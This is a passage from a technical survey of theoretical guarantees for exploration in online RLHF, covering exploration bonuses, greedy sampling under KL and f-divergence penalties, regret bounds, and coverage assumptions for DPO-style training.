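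The bound applies to a multi-armed bandit with no prompts and no features that link responses. At β = 0, its leading term includes A²·R_max·√(T log T). With ten responses and R_max = 1, and ignoring constants, this term alone keeps the bound on the average gap above 0.1 for about 17 million rounds. The bound is meaningless for a language model, which has 10^470 possible responses. The sampling rule is easier to transfer than the theorem because it only requires keeping the previous checkpoint. Anthropic similarly pairs models from different points in training.

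### A bonus that cancels itself

In *General Exploratory Bonus*, Li and colleagues object to the bonus itself rather than the choice of pairs. They argue that the bonus in its original form, V(r), doesn't encourage exploration, and they find that under some penalties it draws the policy back to responses the reference policy already favors.

Their Lemma 3.1 covers the usual KL penalty. Fit one reward by maximum likelihood and another by maximum likelihood plus a multiple of V(r), then take the KL-regularized optimal policy for each. The lemma states that both procedures yield the same set of policies. The proof takes two lines. The value can be written as

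V(r) = β·log E[exp(r(x, a)/β)], with a drawn from π_ref.

With DPO's substitution r = β·log(π/π_ref), the average becomes E[π/π_ref], which is the sum of π over all responses and equals 1. Its logarithm is zero for every policy, so the bonus vanishes and only the DPO loss remains.

However, the substitution implicitly chooses a constant. Comparisons determine a reward only up to an added constant, and adding a constant to r raises V(r) by the same amount. DPO's formula picks the constant that makes V(r) zero. In the earlier table with responses A, B and C, where the reference policy's average reward was zero, the three possible rewards for C gave values of 0.11, 0.24 and 1.03. Subtracting each value from its own reward function makes all three values zero, so the bonus is the same for all three.

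Cen, Mei and colleagues had noticed this ambiguity, so VPO fixes the average reward under the calibration policy at zero, which keeps the bonus from canceling. SELM subtracts the reference policy's reward, which has the same effect. The lemma is therefore correct about the uncalibrated objective but doesn't apply to the losses that VPO, XPO and SELM minimize. Li and colleagues accept that these losses work in practice, but they object that the justification is inconsistent, since VPO's rejected responses needn't have an average reward of zero. They also object that the derivations don't extend beyond the KL penalty.

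The pull toward the reference policy appears when a different divergence replaces KL. Under forward KL, which averages log(π_ref/π) over the reference policy's responses, the uncalibrated bonus becomes

E[log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x))], with a drawn from π_ref.

Maximizing this raises the probability of the reference policy's responses, the opposite of what XPO does, and the maximum is at π = π_ref. Li and colleagues prove the same for the Hellinger distance and a wider family of penalties. For the standard penalty, however, the lemma shows that the bonus has no effect, so the claim in the paper's abstract that existing bonuses favor familiar responses "under KL" is stronger than the lemma.

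Calibration would also help with these other penalties. For any of these divergences, the penalty is zero at the reference policy, so V(r) is at least that policy's average reward. The difference between V(r) and this average is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when the reference policy is already optimal for r. A learner that tries to increase this difference has to move away from the reference policy.

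### The General Exploratory Bonus

Li and colleagues propose a different correction. They first define optimism by a condition on derivatives, which requires the bonus to raise a response's probability more strongly, or lower it less strongly, the less often past policies have sampled that response. They then replace the reward inside the bonus with one that also depends on π_ref, chosen so that the condition holds. For the KL penalty, the result is the average of u(π(a|x)) over the reference policy's responses, where u can be any decreasing function that stays above 1. Additive constants don't matter, so −π, 1/π and −log π all qualify. XPO and SELM use −log π, so their bonus also meets the condition.

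The strength of the bonus depends on the choice of u. If a long response has probability 10^−40, the term 1/π is 10^40, while −π is practically zero and hardly changes when the probability doubles. Li and colleagues therefore tune the bonus's weight using the ratio of the bonus to the main loss. Performance was stable when this ratio was between 10^−6 and 10^−2. They also compute the bonus only on rejected responses, so that it doesn't lower the probability of preferred ones.

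The condition is much weaker than low regret. The analysis uses π_ref in place of everything past policies have sampled, so a response that π_ref almost never gives counts as unexplored even after the judge has seen it a thousand times, and the bonus doesn't decline as labels accumulate. The theorem doesn't cover which pairs the judge compares, so it solves neither of Li and Yan's problems.

### An opponent that improves in stages

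Chen and colleagues aimed to remove the factor exponential in R_max. Comparisons with a weak policy's responses can't distinguish between two strong responses, so their algorithm, SE-POPO, improves the comparison policy between runs of a subroutine called POPO. In each round of POPO, the current policy generates one response and the comparison policy, which stays fixed during the run, generates the other. The update then maximizes the DPO log-likelihood plus α times the predicted probability that the new policy's response beats the comparison policy's.

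This bonus can't exceed 1. In the example with the weak, good and best responses, raising the good response's estimated reward from 8 to 10 raises its predicted win rate against the weak one by only 0.0003. The learner is optimistic about win rates, so a higher reward estimate for a response that already wins adds almost nothing.

POPO on its own guarantees a low preference regret, meaning that the policy wins nearly as often against this opponent as the best response would. After T rounds, up to a constant, the regret is at most

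√(d·T·log(T/d)·log(N/δ)) + β·T·C_KL,

where N is the number of candidate reward functions and C_KL is the divergence of the best policy from π_ref. Against a poor opponent, a high win rate leaves a lot of room for lost reward. It does guarantee some progress, though, because a response that wins well over half the time must have a higher reward.

SE-POPO therefore mixes the policies from the first stage in equal parts and uses the mixture as the opponent in the next stage. In the example, the first stage would produce a mixture of mostly good and best responses, and the second would compare these with each other. As long as the opponent's reward is far below that of the best response, each stage raises it by at least a constant, so about R_max stages are enough. By then the policy's responses are rarely much better than the opponent's, and the loss of reward is at most only 20·R_max times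 the preference regret.

The final policy has an unregularized gap of at most ε after a number of comparisons of order

d·R_max^7·log(N/δ)/ε².

XPO's bound on the gap implies a number that grows at least as fast as e^(4R_max):

| R_max | R_max^7 | e^(4R_max) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 55 |
| 5 | 78,125 | 490 million |
| 10 | 10 million | 2.4 × 10^17 |

The polynomial bound is a large improvement, but with d = 1,000, R_max = 10 and ε = 0.1, it still comes to 10^12 comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors.

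The theorem also makes the demanding assumption that the probability of winning is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and both responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward may be a weighted sum of features, but the win probability is a logistic function of the difference between two rewards, so it isn't linear in those features. Any finite problem has features that make the probabilities linear, for instance one per pair of responses, but d is then as large as the number of pairs. If d had to grow exponentially with R_max for some class of rewards, the exponential factor that the theorem removes would return through d. Chen and colleagues extend the result to nonlinear classes using a more general complexity measure, but that measure might also have to grow exponentially with R_max.

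The term with C_KL requires β to shrink faster than 1/√T. It also requires the reference policy to give the best response a reasonable probability, though only the logarithm of that probability matters.

The implementation drops part of the bonus. Computing the predicted win rate requires fresh responses from the policy at every gradient step, which was too slow, so Chen and colleagues keep only

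σ(−β·log[π(b|x)/π_ref(b|x)]),

averaged over the comparison policy's responses b. They show that this changes the bonus by at most β/2 times a KL divergence, so nearly the same regret bound holds. The shortened bonus closely resembles XPO's, since it also lowers the probability of the opponent's responses, but the logistic function limits how much there is to gain. Both bonuses have a side effect, which is that they encourage longer responses. Chen and colleagues suspect that the part they dropped would have counteracted it.

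XPO could also use a better comparison policy. Xie and colleagues note that their guarantee extends to any fixed comparison policy and to some that change over time, such as an equal mixture of all policies so far. Their bound for these variants still contains the exponential factor.

### A bonus built from past comparisons

All the bonuses so far ignore which pairs the judge has already compared, except through the fit to the labels. DEPO, by Zhang and colleagues, brings back the matrix V, which records the feature differences of all past pairs. It adds the uncertainty about a pair to POPO's bonus:

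σ( β·log[π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)] − β·log[π(b|x)/π_ref(b|x)] + w·‖z‖_{V⁻¹} ),

averaged over responses a from the new policy and b from the comparison policy. Here z is the feature difference of the pair and w the width of the confidence set. The expression is an upper bound on the probability that a beats b. A policy can increase it by giving responses that differ from the opponent's in a direction that past comparisons have neglected. The incentive fades as those comparisons accumulate, which the General Exploratory Bonus doesn't provide for.

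For linear rewards in a finite class of N candidates, the preference regret is at most of order

√T·log(N/δ) + e^(O(S))·d·√T,

where S caps the length of the weight vector. The factor e^(O(S)) is the curvature constant again, so DEPO gives up the main advantage of SE-POPO's bound.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound for tasks in which every direction of the feature space keeps receiving data. If the average of zzᵀ is at least γ in every direction and in every round, the second term becomes

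e^(O(S))·√d·(√(T/γ) + 1/γ²).

The paper presents this bound as an improvement on d√T for easy tasks, but its other assumptions rule that out. Feature differences have length at most 1, so their average squares over d directions add up to at most 1. This means γ can't exceed 1/d, and √(dT/γ) is at least d√T. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound for diverse tasks is therefore never smaller than the general one, and it has the extra 1/γ² term. With the 512 features used in the experiments, that term multiplied by √d is at least 5.9 million.

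The practical version departs further from the theory. Like Chen and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues avoid fresh sampling, so they evaluate the bonus only on pairs the judge has already compared. The uncertainty of such a pair doesn't depend on the policy, so it can change how hard training pushes on old pairs but can't direct the policy toward new ones. The effect on old pairs is also small. At the default setting, a pair of median uncertainty adds about 0.02 to the number inside σ, which changes the slope of σ, and hence the push, by at most 2%. The printed training formula also has a plus sign before the log-ratio of the comparison response, so it would raise that response's probability, whereas dropping the first log-ratio from the theoretical bonus would leave a minus sign. Any advantage DEPO shows over POPO in experiments is therefore hard to attribute to DEPO's measure of uncertainty.

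### What the repairs assume

| Repair | Main assumptions | What the theorem bounds | Exponential in the reward range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Yan | Bradley–Terry rewards; no prompts; A unrelated responses; a limit on how far π_ref departs from the judge's preferences | KL-regularized regret, T^((β+1)/(β+2)) times a polynomial in A | no |
| General Exploratory Bonus | π_ref represents all past sampling | no regret; a condition on the bonus's derivatives | not applicable |
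| SE-POPO | Bradley–Terry rewards with win probabilities linear in d features; β below 1/√T; bounded C_KL | reward gap of the final policy, ε after d·R_max^7/ε² comparisons | no, unless through d |
| DEPO | Bradley–Terry rewards linear in d known features; a finite class of rewards | preference regret, d√T | yes |

The three regret results measure different shortfalls, so their rates aren't directly comparable. All three also assume that each update finds the exact optimum of its objective, so they share XPO's difficulty with non-convex losses.

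Li and Yan assume that responses are unrelated, while Chen and colleagues assume known features. Despite these incompatible assumptions, both groups conclude that the opponent should improve along with the learner. Li and Yan replace the opponent in every round, but Chen and colleagues hold it fixed for a whole stage so that regret within the stage is measured against a single policy. The two schedules are nearly the same for a developer who trains in a few large batches.

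## KL regularization and the case for greedy sampling

The KL penalty provides some exploration by itself, because the optimal policy gives positive probability to every response the reference policy can produce. A learner can therefore leave out the exploration bonus, fit a reward to the labels and sample from the KL-regularized policy for that reward. The regret of this greedy sampling, measured by the KL-regularized objective, grows only like log T, but with a constant factor that grows exponentially as the penalty weight β shrinks.

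### Why small errors cost so little

Let e(a) be the error in the estimated reward of response a on some prompt. The learned policy π̂ and the optimal policy π∗ come from the same formula, so π̂ is π∗ with each probability multiplied by exp(e(a)/β) and rescaled. Now move from one to the other gradually. Let π_s be π∗ reweighted by exp(s·e(a)/β), so that s = 0 gives π∗ and s = 1 gives π̂. The gap of π_s is β·KL(π_s‖π∗), and differentiating it gives

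d(gap)/ds = (s/β)·Var_s(e),

where Var_s(e) is the variance of the error over responses drawn from π_s. The slope is zero at s = 0 because π∗ is the optimum. Integrating from 0 to 1 gives

gap ≤ (1/(2β))·(the largest Var_s(e) along the way).

The gap is therefore on the order of the squared error divided by β. An error that is the same for every response has no variance and adds nothing to the gap.

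In the earlier example with good, fair and poor responses and β = 0.5, the errors were −0.4, 0.2 and 0. Their variance is 0.066 under π∗ and 0.045 under π̂. Since 2β = 1, the gap should lie between these two variances, and it was 0.053. Halving the errors reduced the gap to 0.015, a little more than a quarter of its original size.

Without a KL penalty, the best policy always gives the same response to a prompt. If the reward estimates rank the second-best response first, the learner loses the full difference in reward between the best two responses, which can be as large as the combined error in their estimated rewards.

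Suppose the error shrinks like 1/√t, the usual rate for an average of t noisy labels. Gaps proportional to the error add up to about 2√T over T rounds, while gaps proportional to the squared error add up to about log T.

For linear rewards with d features, the determinant argument turns this into regret of order d²·log T/β. This bound has the same form as the one for problems with a margin Δ, with β replacing Δ. The developer can choose β but not Δ, which depends on the prompts and the judge.

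The squared-error bound on the gap improves on the older bound, which is a multiple of the error itself, only when the error is smaller than β. At β = 0.02, estimating the reward difference of a single evenly matched pair to within β takes about 10,000 comparisons. With d = 1,000 features, d²·log T/β falls below d√T only after about two trillion rounds, ignoring constants.

### Two batches, or a bonus

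Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, used the squared error to prove that the number of comparisons needed for a gap of ε can grow like 1/ε. Earlier proofs gave 1/ε². They also showed that for ε below 1/256 and β below 1/4, no algorithm can guarantee a gap of ε on every problem with fewer comparisons than the order of

min( log N/(βε), log N/ε² ),

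where N is the number of reward functions needed to approximate the whole class. The two terms are equal at ε = β. At β = 0.02 and ε = 0.001, the first is 20 times smaller than the second.

The algorithm has two stages and uses no exploration bonus. In the first, the reference policy generates the responses, and the learner fits a reward to the labels. In the second, the KL-regularized policy for that reward generates the responses, and the learner refits the reward on all the data. The first stage has to be large enough to bring the reward error below β on every response. All later policies then assign each response the same probability to within a constant factor, so the second stage samples from nearly the same distribution as the final policy. The two-stage design suits a laboratory that collects labels in a few large batches.

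The first stage needs most of the comparisons, on the order of D²·log N/β², while the second needs on the order of log N/(βε). For preference labels, both carry a factor exponential in the range of rewards. D² measures how badly the reference policy covers the responses: the largest squared difference between two candidate rewards on any single response, relative to their average squared difference on the reference policy's responses. With 1,000 linear features, D² is at least about 1,000. If D² is 1,000 and β = 0.02, the first stage needs about 50 times as many comparisons as the second at ε = 0.001, and the second needs more only when ε is below 0.00002.

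Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the coverage assumption with optimism. Their algorithm, KL-UCB, adds the uncertainty about each response to its estimated reward and samples from the KL-regularized policy for the sum. The regret is of order

(1/β)·d·log(NT/δ),

where d is the eluder dimension. KL-UCB observes a noisy score for each response and not a comparison.

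Older proofs for optimistic learners bounded the gap by the learner's uncertainty minus β·KL(π∗‖π_t), then dropped the second term, which led to a √T regret bound. The new proof keeps the effect of the penalty and also uses optimism in a second way. Its bound on the gap involves intermediate policies π_s, from which nobody samples. But if the estimate plus the bonus is at least the true reward on every response, the mean squared error is largest at s = 1, where π_s is the learner's own policy. The learner samples its responses from this policy, so the data reduce the same error that bounds the gap.

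Zhao and colleagues also extend the logarithmic rate to multi-step problems, where it is multiplied by the square of the number of steps. They connect their result with the observation that RLHF improves very large models with only tens of thousands of samples. The bound is too loose to explain this, because with 1,000 linear features and β = 0.02, it guarantees an average gap below 1 only after about a billion rounds.

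### Greedy sampling with a reference response

Wu and colleagues get logarithmic regret from comparisons without a bonus by pairing each greedy response with one from π_ref. Their proof again has to control errors under policies that are never sampled. It uses the fact that, for rewards between 0 and 1, no candidate policy can make a response more than exp(1/β) times as likely as the reference does. A response that some candidate gives half the time therefore has a reference probability of at least exp(−1/β)/2, so it will eventually appear in the data. A small average error on the data then implies a small average error under every candidate, though the bound is larger by a factor exponential in 1/β.

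The same argument works for a fixed dataset. Greedy sampling reaches a gap of ε after a number of comparisons of order

(1/β)·exp(2/β)·C·log(N/δ)/ε,

where C measures how well the dataset covers pairs of responses from π_ref. C is 1 when π_ref wrote all the responses. Zhu and colleagues had shown that picking the response with the highest fitted reward can fail on a fixed dataset of any size, but their example has no KL penalty. The penalty stops the policy from putting all its probability on a response that looks good because of a few lucky labels.

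In simulations, Wu and colleagues compared greedy sampling with optimistic methods on a problem with six responses and prompts described by five numbers. For Bradley–Terry rewards, the optimistic learner added a bonus at one of two strengths. For general preferences, where the exact optimistic policy is hard to compute, it drew several candidates from the greedy policy and used the best as the second response. The regret curves had nearly the same shape, though regret was slightly higher for greedy sampling. The simulations used β = 1, which keeps the policy close to the reference and lets greedy sampling explore well, so they provide little evidence about how the methods compare at β = 0.02.

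### An exponential delay inside a logarithmic bound

This guarantee and the proof by Xie and colleagues that online DPO can waste exponentially many rounds are both correct, although they seem to conflict. The example from Xie and colleagues, with a mediocre response and a rare good one, can also trap the loop of Wu and colleagues, because that loop also draws its first pair entirely from π_ref. At β = 0.02, the learner loses 0.37 in every round that it keeps π_ref.

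A regret bound proportional to log T allows this because its constant can be large enough to cover any initial delay. The table compares the proved delay with the factor in the bound. Wu and colleagues state that factor as exp(1/β), but *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) goes through the proof for Bradley–Terry rewards and finds that it gives (1/β)·exp(2/β).

| β | Rounds that greedy sampling can waste, ½·exp(1/(8β)) | Factor as stated, exp(1/β) | Factor from the proof, (1/β)·exp(2/β) |
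|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 22,000 | 4.9 × 10^9 |
| 0.02 | 259 | 5.2 × 10^21 | 1.3 × 10^45 |
| 0.01 | 134,000 | 2.7 × 10^43 | 7.2 × 10^88 |

At β = 0.02, greedy sampling can fail for 259 rounds, and its guarantee becomes informative only after more than 10^21 rounds. Nobody has proved how badly it can do between those two points.

In the example, the true delay is near the lower end. The good response beats the mediocre one 62% of the time, so the learner needs a few dozen comparisons between them to rule out a 50% win rate. While it still samples from π_ref, it compares the two only about once every 259 rounds, so the delay is thousands of rounds. After that, the learner settles on the right policy and adds almost no regret.

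Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. The example shows that some exponential factor is necessary unless further assumptions exclude problems of this kind, but the exponent might be as small as 1/(8β). The two-stage algorithm doesn't avoid an exponential factor either. Its coverage measure D² is of order exp(1/(8β)) in this example, since π_ref almost never gives the good response. KL-UCB's bound has no exponential factor, which is the main theoretical argument for keeping the bonus when β is small.

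### Doing without the eluder dimension

The bounds for KL-UCB and for greedy sampling both contain the eluder dimension, which can be very large for rich classes of rewards. Wang and colleagues remove it from the bound for greedy sampling by using the limit on candidate policies a second time.

Their proof is short. Consider first a learner that sees scores. After t − 1 rounds, the fitted reward has a total squared error of order log(NT/δ) under the policies that wrote the data. Any two candidate policies differ by at most a factor of exp(2/β) on any response. So each past policy also tested whatever the current policy is likely to do, and the mean squared error under every candidate is at most of order

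exp(2/β)·log(NT/δ)/t.

The gap is at most 1/β times this error. Adding up 1/t over the rounds gives regret of order

(1/β)·exp(2/β)·log T·log(NT/δ).

The bound has the same form for Wu and colleagues' comparison loop with Bradley–Terry rewards. It does not include the eluder dimension because no policy can change enough to produce data that earlier policies never covered.

Wang and colleagues also extend KL-UCB to comparisons. Ignoring logarithms and the size of the class, regret with optimism is at most of order d/β or √(dT), whichever is smaller, where d is the eluder dimension. Greedy sampling therefore has the better bound when exp(2/β)·log T is less than d. The table shows where this happens for 10,000 rounds.

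| Eluder dimension | Greedy sampling has the better bound when β is above |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.43 |
| 10^6 | 0.17 |
| 10^12 | 0.08 |

At β = 0.02, the eluder dimension would have to exceed 10^44. Some classes are that large, such as one where any of 10^470 possible responses could be the only good one, but then neither bound is useful.

The crossover is between upper bounds, so the algorithms' actual regret may cross at a different value of 1/β. Wang and colleagues simulated a problem with three prompts, three responses and five candidate rewards, in which the learner observed scores. They ran both algorithms for 5,000 rounds, ten times each, at values of 1/β from 0.5 to 2,000. Greedy sampling had much lower regret when 1/β was small or moderate. At larger values, KL-UCB had lower regret because the greedy policy could concentrate on a response that only seemed best. For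 a reward class this small, the eluder dimension is at most a few dozen, which puts the theoretical crossover at a 1/β of about 1, but greedy sampling apparently kept its advantage beyond that value.

For general preferences, the bound of Wu and colleagues, written out in full, contains the factor (1/β³)·exp(9/β), which is about 10^42 at β = 0.1. With a sharper proof for the same algorithm, Wang and colleagues reduce this factor to (1/β)·exp(1/β), or about 220,000. Some of the difference between the proved delay and the guarantee therefore comes from loose analysis.

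### Bounded regret for the top-ranked response

Kang's criterion, temperature-zero regret, is weaker than the ones these papers use. It scores only the top-ranked response, so it can stop growing while the learner is still adjusting the probabilities of the others.

The proof separates rewards that always rank the right response highest from rewards that sometimes rank a wrong one highest. Under Kang's assumptions, each reward that makes such mistakes predicts the labels worse than the true reward by at least some fixed amount. The probability that such a reward is still the best fit to t comparisons shrinks exponentially with t, so the sum of these probabilities over all rounds is finite. With a fixed dataset from π_ref, the expected gap also shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons, so the number needed for a gap of ε grows only as log(1/ε).

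The constant is again exponential in 1/β. Kang's loop draws both responses from the current policy, and the proof has to translate the results back to pairs from π_ref. Suppose rewards lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and every wrong reward has an expected log-loss at least 0.01 higher than the true reward's on pairs from π_ref. Even at β = 1, the bound on total regret is then about 200 million times the largest possible gap, multiplied by the logarithm of the size of the class. At β = 0.1, the bound is larger by a factor of exp(36), or about 4 × 10^15.

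The result depends largely on the margin assumption, which requires the best response to beat every other by at least Δ on almost every prompt, both under the true reward and under every reward in the class that the learner searches. Two rewards that differ by less than Δ/2 everywhere then have the same best response. Kang also assumes that the class is compact, so finitely many groups of such similar rewards cover it. The class therefore contains only finitely many rules for choosing the best response, with a clear separation between them. Learning becomes a test among finitely many hypotheses, and exponentially small error probabilities are normal for such tests.

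Most familiar classes violate the assumption. A linear class that allows all weights to be zero contains a reward that ties every response. More generally, a gradual change from a reward that favors response A to one that favors response B must pass through a tie. Kang defends the margin by noting that users may not notice very small differences in quality. This is a good reason to ignore small losses, but the theorem requires that near-ties never occur.

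The simulation shows how restrictive a margin can be even for a single reward. Kang generated random problems with six responses until one had a margin of at least 0.2 on all 20,000 prompts. The first 46 failed, and the 47th had a margin of 0.27. Kang acknowledges that the simulation didn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions, because the reward class the learner searched still contained the all-zero reward. But the gap fell to nearly zero at β = 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so the assumptions may be stronger than necessary, at least for problems like this one.

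Kang also fitted two curves to the results with fixed datasets of up to 1,000 comparisons. An exponential decay explained 87.5% of the variation in the logarithm of the gap, and a decay proportional to 1/n explained 65.6%. Some of the exponential curve's better fit came from having two adjustable parameters instead of one.

### Other penalties and cyclic preferences

The usual penalty, the reverse KL divergence, belongs to a large family called f-divergences. An f-divergence averages f(π/π_ref) over the reference policy's responses, where f is convex and f(1) = 0. Choosing f(x) = x·log x gives reverse KL, and f(x) = −log x gives forward KL. Researchers have tried alternatives to reverse KL because a policy can still exploit errors in the reward model under that penalty.

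The researchers behind the greedy-sampling theorem extended the fast rate to this family. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, require that the slope of f have no finite value at zero, so that the optimal policy never drops a response completely. This excludes total variation and the plain chi-squared divergence. For the remaining penalties, an optimistic algorithm has regret of order

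(C_f/β)·d·log(NT/δ).

The constant C_f measures how strongly a change in a response's reward can change the logarithm of its probability. For the usual penalty, it is 1. For forward KL, it equals the largest factor by which an optimal policy can raise a reference probability, so it can be very large when good responses are rare under the reference policy. Adding (x − 1)² to the usual f lowers the constant to 1/(1 + 2m), where m is the smallest ratio of an optimal policy's probability to the reference probability. If an optimal policy makes some response much less likely than the reference policy does, m is close to zero and the constant barely improves.

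A second algorithm does not compute uncertainty. It samples responses in proportion to how much their probabilities would change if the estimated reward changed, because reward errors matter most where this change is largest. It sometimes also compares a response drawn to favor high estimated reward with one drawn to favor low estimated reward. Under the usual KL penalty, a response's sensitivity to the reward is proportional to its probability, so the first rule amounts to sampling from the current greedy policy. The final gap shrinks like 1/T, but the theorem is asymptotic and does not state how many rounds are needed before the guarantee holds.

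Wu and colleagues simulated both algorithms with ten responses and a 25-dimensional reward, under two penalties other than KL. The sensitivity-based method did best, and greedy sampling was competitive, although they prove nothing about greedy sampling for these penalties. They also report smaller gaps under these penalties than under KL. The smaller gaps don't show that the model earns more reward, because each gap is measured against the optimum under its own penalty, and a stronger penalty keeps that optimum closer to the starting policy.

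Lee and colleagues prove a fast rate for preferences that may be cyclic. They give the probability that response a beats response b as

μ( φ(a)ᵀ Θ φ(b) ),

where φ lists the features of a response and μ is an increasing function such as the logistic. Swapping a and b reverses the sign of the number inside μ, which makes the two win probabilities add up to one. The matrix Θ can encode a cycle.

The gap now measures how badly the policy does against its strongest opponent, and it is again at most on the order of the squared estimation error divided by β. The proof requires only a symmetric game, in which both players face the same situation, and a strongly convex penalty, which curves upward at some minimum rate. It doesn't need the KL formula. The penalty limits how far the equilibrium policy can move when the estimated preferences change. The loss is roughly the error times this movement,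 which is itself proportional to the error.

Their regret bound for greedy sampling is of order d⁴·(log T)²/β or d²·√T·log T, whichever is smaller. They avoid a factor exponential in 1/β by assuming feature diversity, which means that the learner can use an exploration policy whose responses vary by at least C_min on average in every direction of the feature space. The logarithmic bound is also proportional to 1/C_min. Lee and colleagues mainly have in mind a C_min that stays near 1 as the number of features grows. But if features have Euclidean length at most 1, C_min is at most 1/d, for the same reason as γ in the bound for DEPO. The logarithmic bound then grows at least like d⁵, which is 10^15 for 1,000 features.

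A second algorithm explores for a fixed period and then commits to one policy. Its regret is of order √(rT/β), where r is small when Θ has a simple structure. This bound is also multiplied by 1/C_min, so the same limit applies, although the paper presents the bound as free of any power of d.

In the two-response example with separate features, whether the exponential delay disappears under the diversity assumption depends on the exploration policy. If the policy chooses each response half the time, C_min is 1/2 and the delay disappears. If the only exploration policy available is π_ref, C_min is exp(−1/(8β)), and the exponential factor returns through 1/C_min.

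## How well the assumptions fit language models

A regret bound limits the number of labels a learner needs, given assumptions about the reference policy, the class of policies, the training procedure and the judge. Some failures of these assumptions only make learning take longer or require more computation, while others keep the learned policy short of the best one however many labels it gets. If the judge prefers the wrong things, the model can behave badly even when the bound holds.

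### Few labels can still require a lot of computation

In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) separately count the responses that someone has to score and the responses that the learner has to generate. The learner receives numerical scores, though they say their main algorithms extend to comparisons. The learner can generate a response from π_ref or from any other policy in a linear class, where each policy reweights π_ref by exp(⟨θ, φ⟩/β).

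What matters for the second cost is the coverage ratio, the largest value of π∗(a|x)/π_ref(a|x). Roughly speaking, this is how many responses one must draw from the reference policy before a good one turns up by chance. Unlike online DPO, XPO does not need that many labels, but Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the cost in computation. Suppose rewards have a range of 1 and the coverage ratio can be as large as C. On some problem with d features, any learner must either obtain scores for at least an eighth of all possible responses or generate a number of responses of order

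min( exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C ).

In the proof, the learner must find a single good response that π_ref rarely gives. It can draw from π_ref until the response appears, which takes about C draws. Or it can try weight vectors one by one until a policy favors that response, but the number of vectors to try grows exponentially with d. In the earlier example with a mediocre and a good response, XPO found the good one after a single round because the class contained only two policies.

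The search over weights also limits what the theorem proves at realistic sizes. With 4,096 features, the expression peaks at about 3,000 when β = 1/16 and is about 2 when β = 0.02. At β = 0.02, coverage determines the floor only when d is above roughly 125,000, and the floor can then be as high as 7 × 10^10 responses. A linear model on frozen features has well under 125,000 dimensions, but the linear approximation of a network whose weights are all trained has billions.

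Foster and colleagues cite several studies that found real models to have favorable coverage on tasks of interest. Coverage may still be poor for whole responses even when it is good for each token. If π∗ doubles the probability of every token in a 100-token response, the probability ratio for the whole response is 2^100, about 10^30. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm whose computation depends on the ratio per token, but it requires a further assumption about what the model can represent.

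Their main algorithm, SpannerSampling, comes close to the lower bound. It generates many pairs from π_ref and requests scores only for pairs whose feature difference is still uncertain. By the determinant argument, only a limited number of pairs can meet this condition, so the learner can keep generating without using up its scores. The algorithm then alternates between fitting a reward and sampling from the KL-regularized policy for that reward, ignoring the estimate for any pair that remains too uncertain. It samples from this policy by drawing responses from π_ref and accepting each with a probability that rises with the estimated reward.

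The theorem requires a polynomial but very large amount of data. With d = 1,000, β = 0.02, a target gap of 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1, it needs about 5 × 10^9 scores and 6 × 10^22 generated responses, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, even if the coverage ratio is 1. The finished policy must also draw a number of samples proportional to the coverage ratio for each answer.

Foster and colleagues also argued that changing the training loss, as XPO does, cannot achieve the same efficiency. Their proof makes choosing an exploration policy as hard as solving a logic puzzle. Unless the policy's weights encode a solution that satisfies many clauses, the policy almost always gives an empty response that reveals nothing. The proof assumes the randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes time exponential in its number of variables n. That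 hypothesis is false, because Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a deterministic algorithm whose running time grows slower than any exponential in n, with a proof formalized in Lean. The argument against XPO therefore no longer holds as published. A weaker hypothesis might be enough to restore it, since the new algorithm does not solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. The coverage floor is unaffected, because its proof only counts samples.

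### Coverage when the comparisons are fixed

Coverage first entered the debate over DPO as an explanation of why offline training tends to do worse. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO with reinforcement learning on a learned reward when both use the same fixed comparisons. "Online" here means that the reinforcement learner generates new responses during training to measure its KL penalty, though it gets no new labels.

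They prove that DPO needs global coverage, which is an upper bound on π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) that holds for every policy π. Suppose there are three responses and π_ref never gives the third. A DPO policy whose implied rewards for the first two are both too low by 0.01 still fits the comparisons perfectly, because they depend only on the difference between the two rewards. At β = 0.1, each of these responses has exp(−0.1), or 90.5%, of its optimal probability. The remaining 9.5% of the probability goes to the third response, which makes the KL penalty infinite because π_ref gives that response zero probability.

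A language model never gives a response a probability of exactly zero, so the penalty would be finite in practice. If the reference probability of the third response were 10^−40, the penalty would lower the policy's KL-regularized value by 0.85. DPO's loss would not reflect this reduction, since it measures the penalty only on responses in the dataset.

Reinforcement learning on a learned reward requires only local coverage, a limit on the ratio for policies within a certain KL divergence of π_ref. If the learned reward never exceeds R′ in absolute value, the trained policy stays within a KL divergence of 2R′/β. Local coverage can still be a demanding requirement. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the KL limit is 20, and a policy within it could give some response e^40 times as often as π_ref does.

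Song and colleagues therefore added to DPO a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabeled responses. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, this raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the divergence from the reference policy from 69 to 49. Some of the advantage of online training thus comes from generating new responses, even without labeling them. An iterative loop has a further safeguard, because its next batch would include the third response in the example fairly often, and the judge could then mark it down.

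### Whether the class contains the answer

For language models, a linear reward does not guarantee realizability, the assumption that the class contains π∗, because the model writes one token at a time. To match π∗, it must give the first token a probability proportional to

π_ref(first token) · (average of exp(r∗/β) over the reference policy's continuations).

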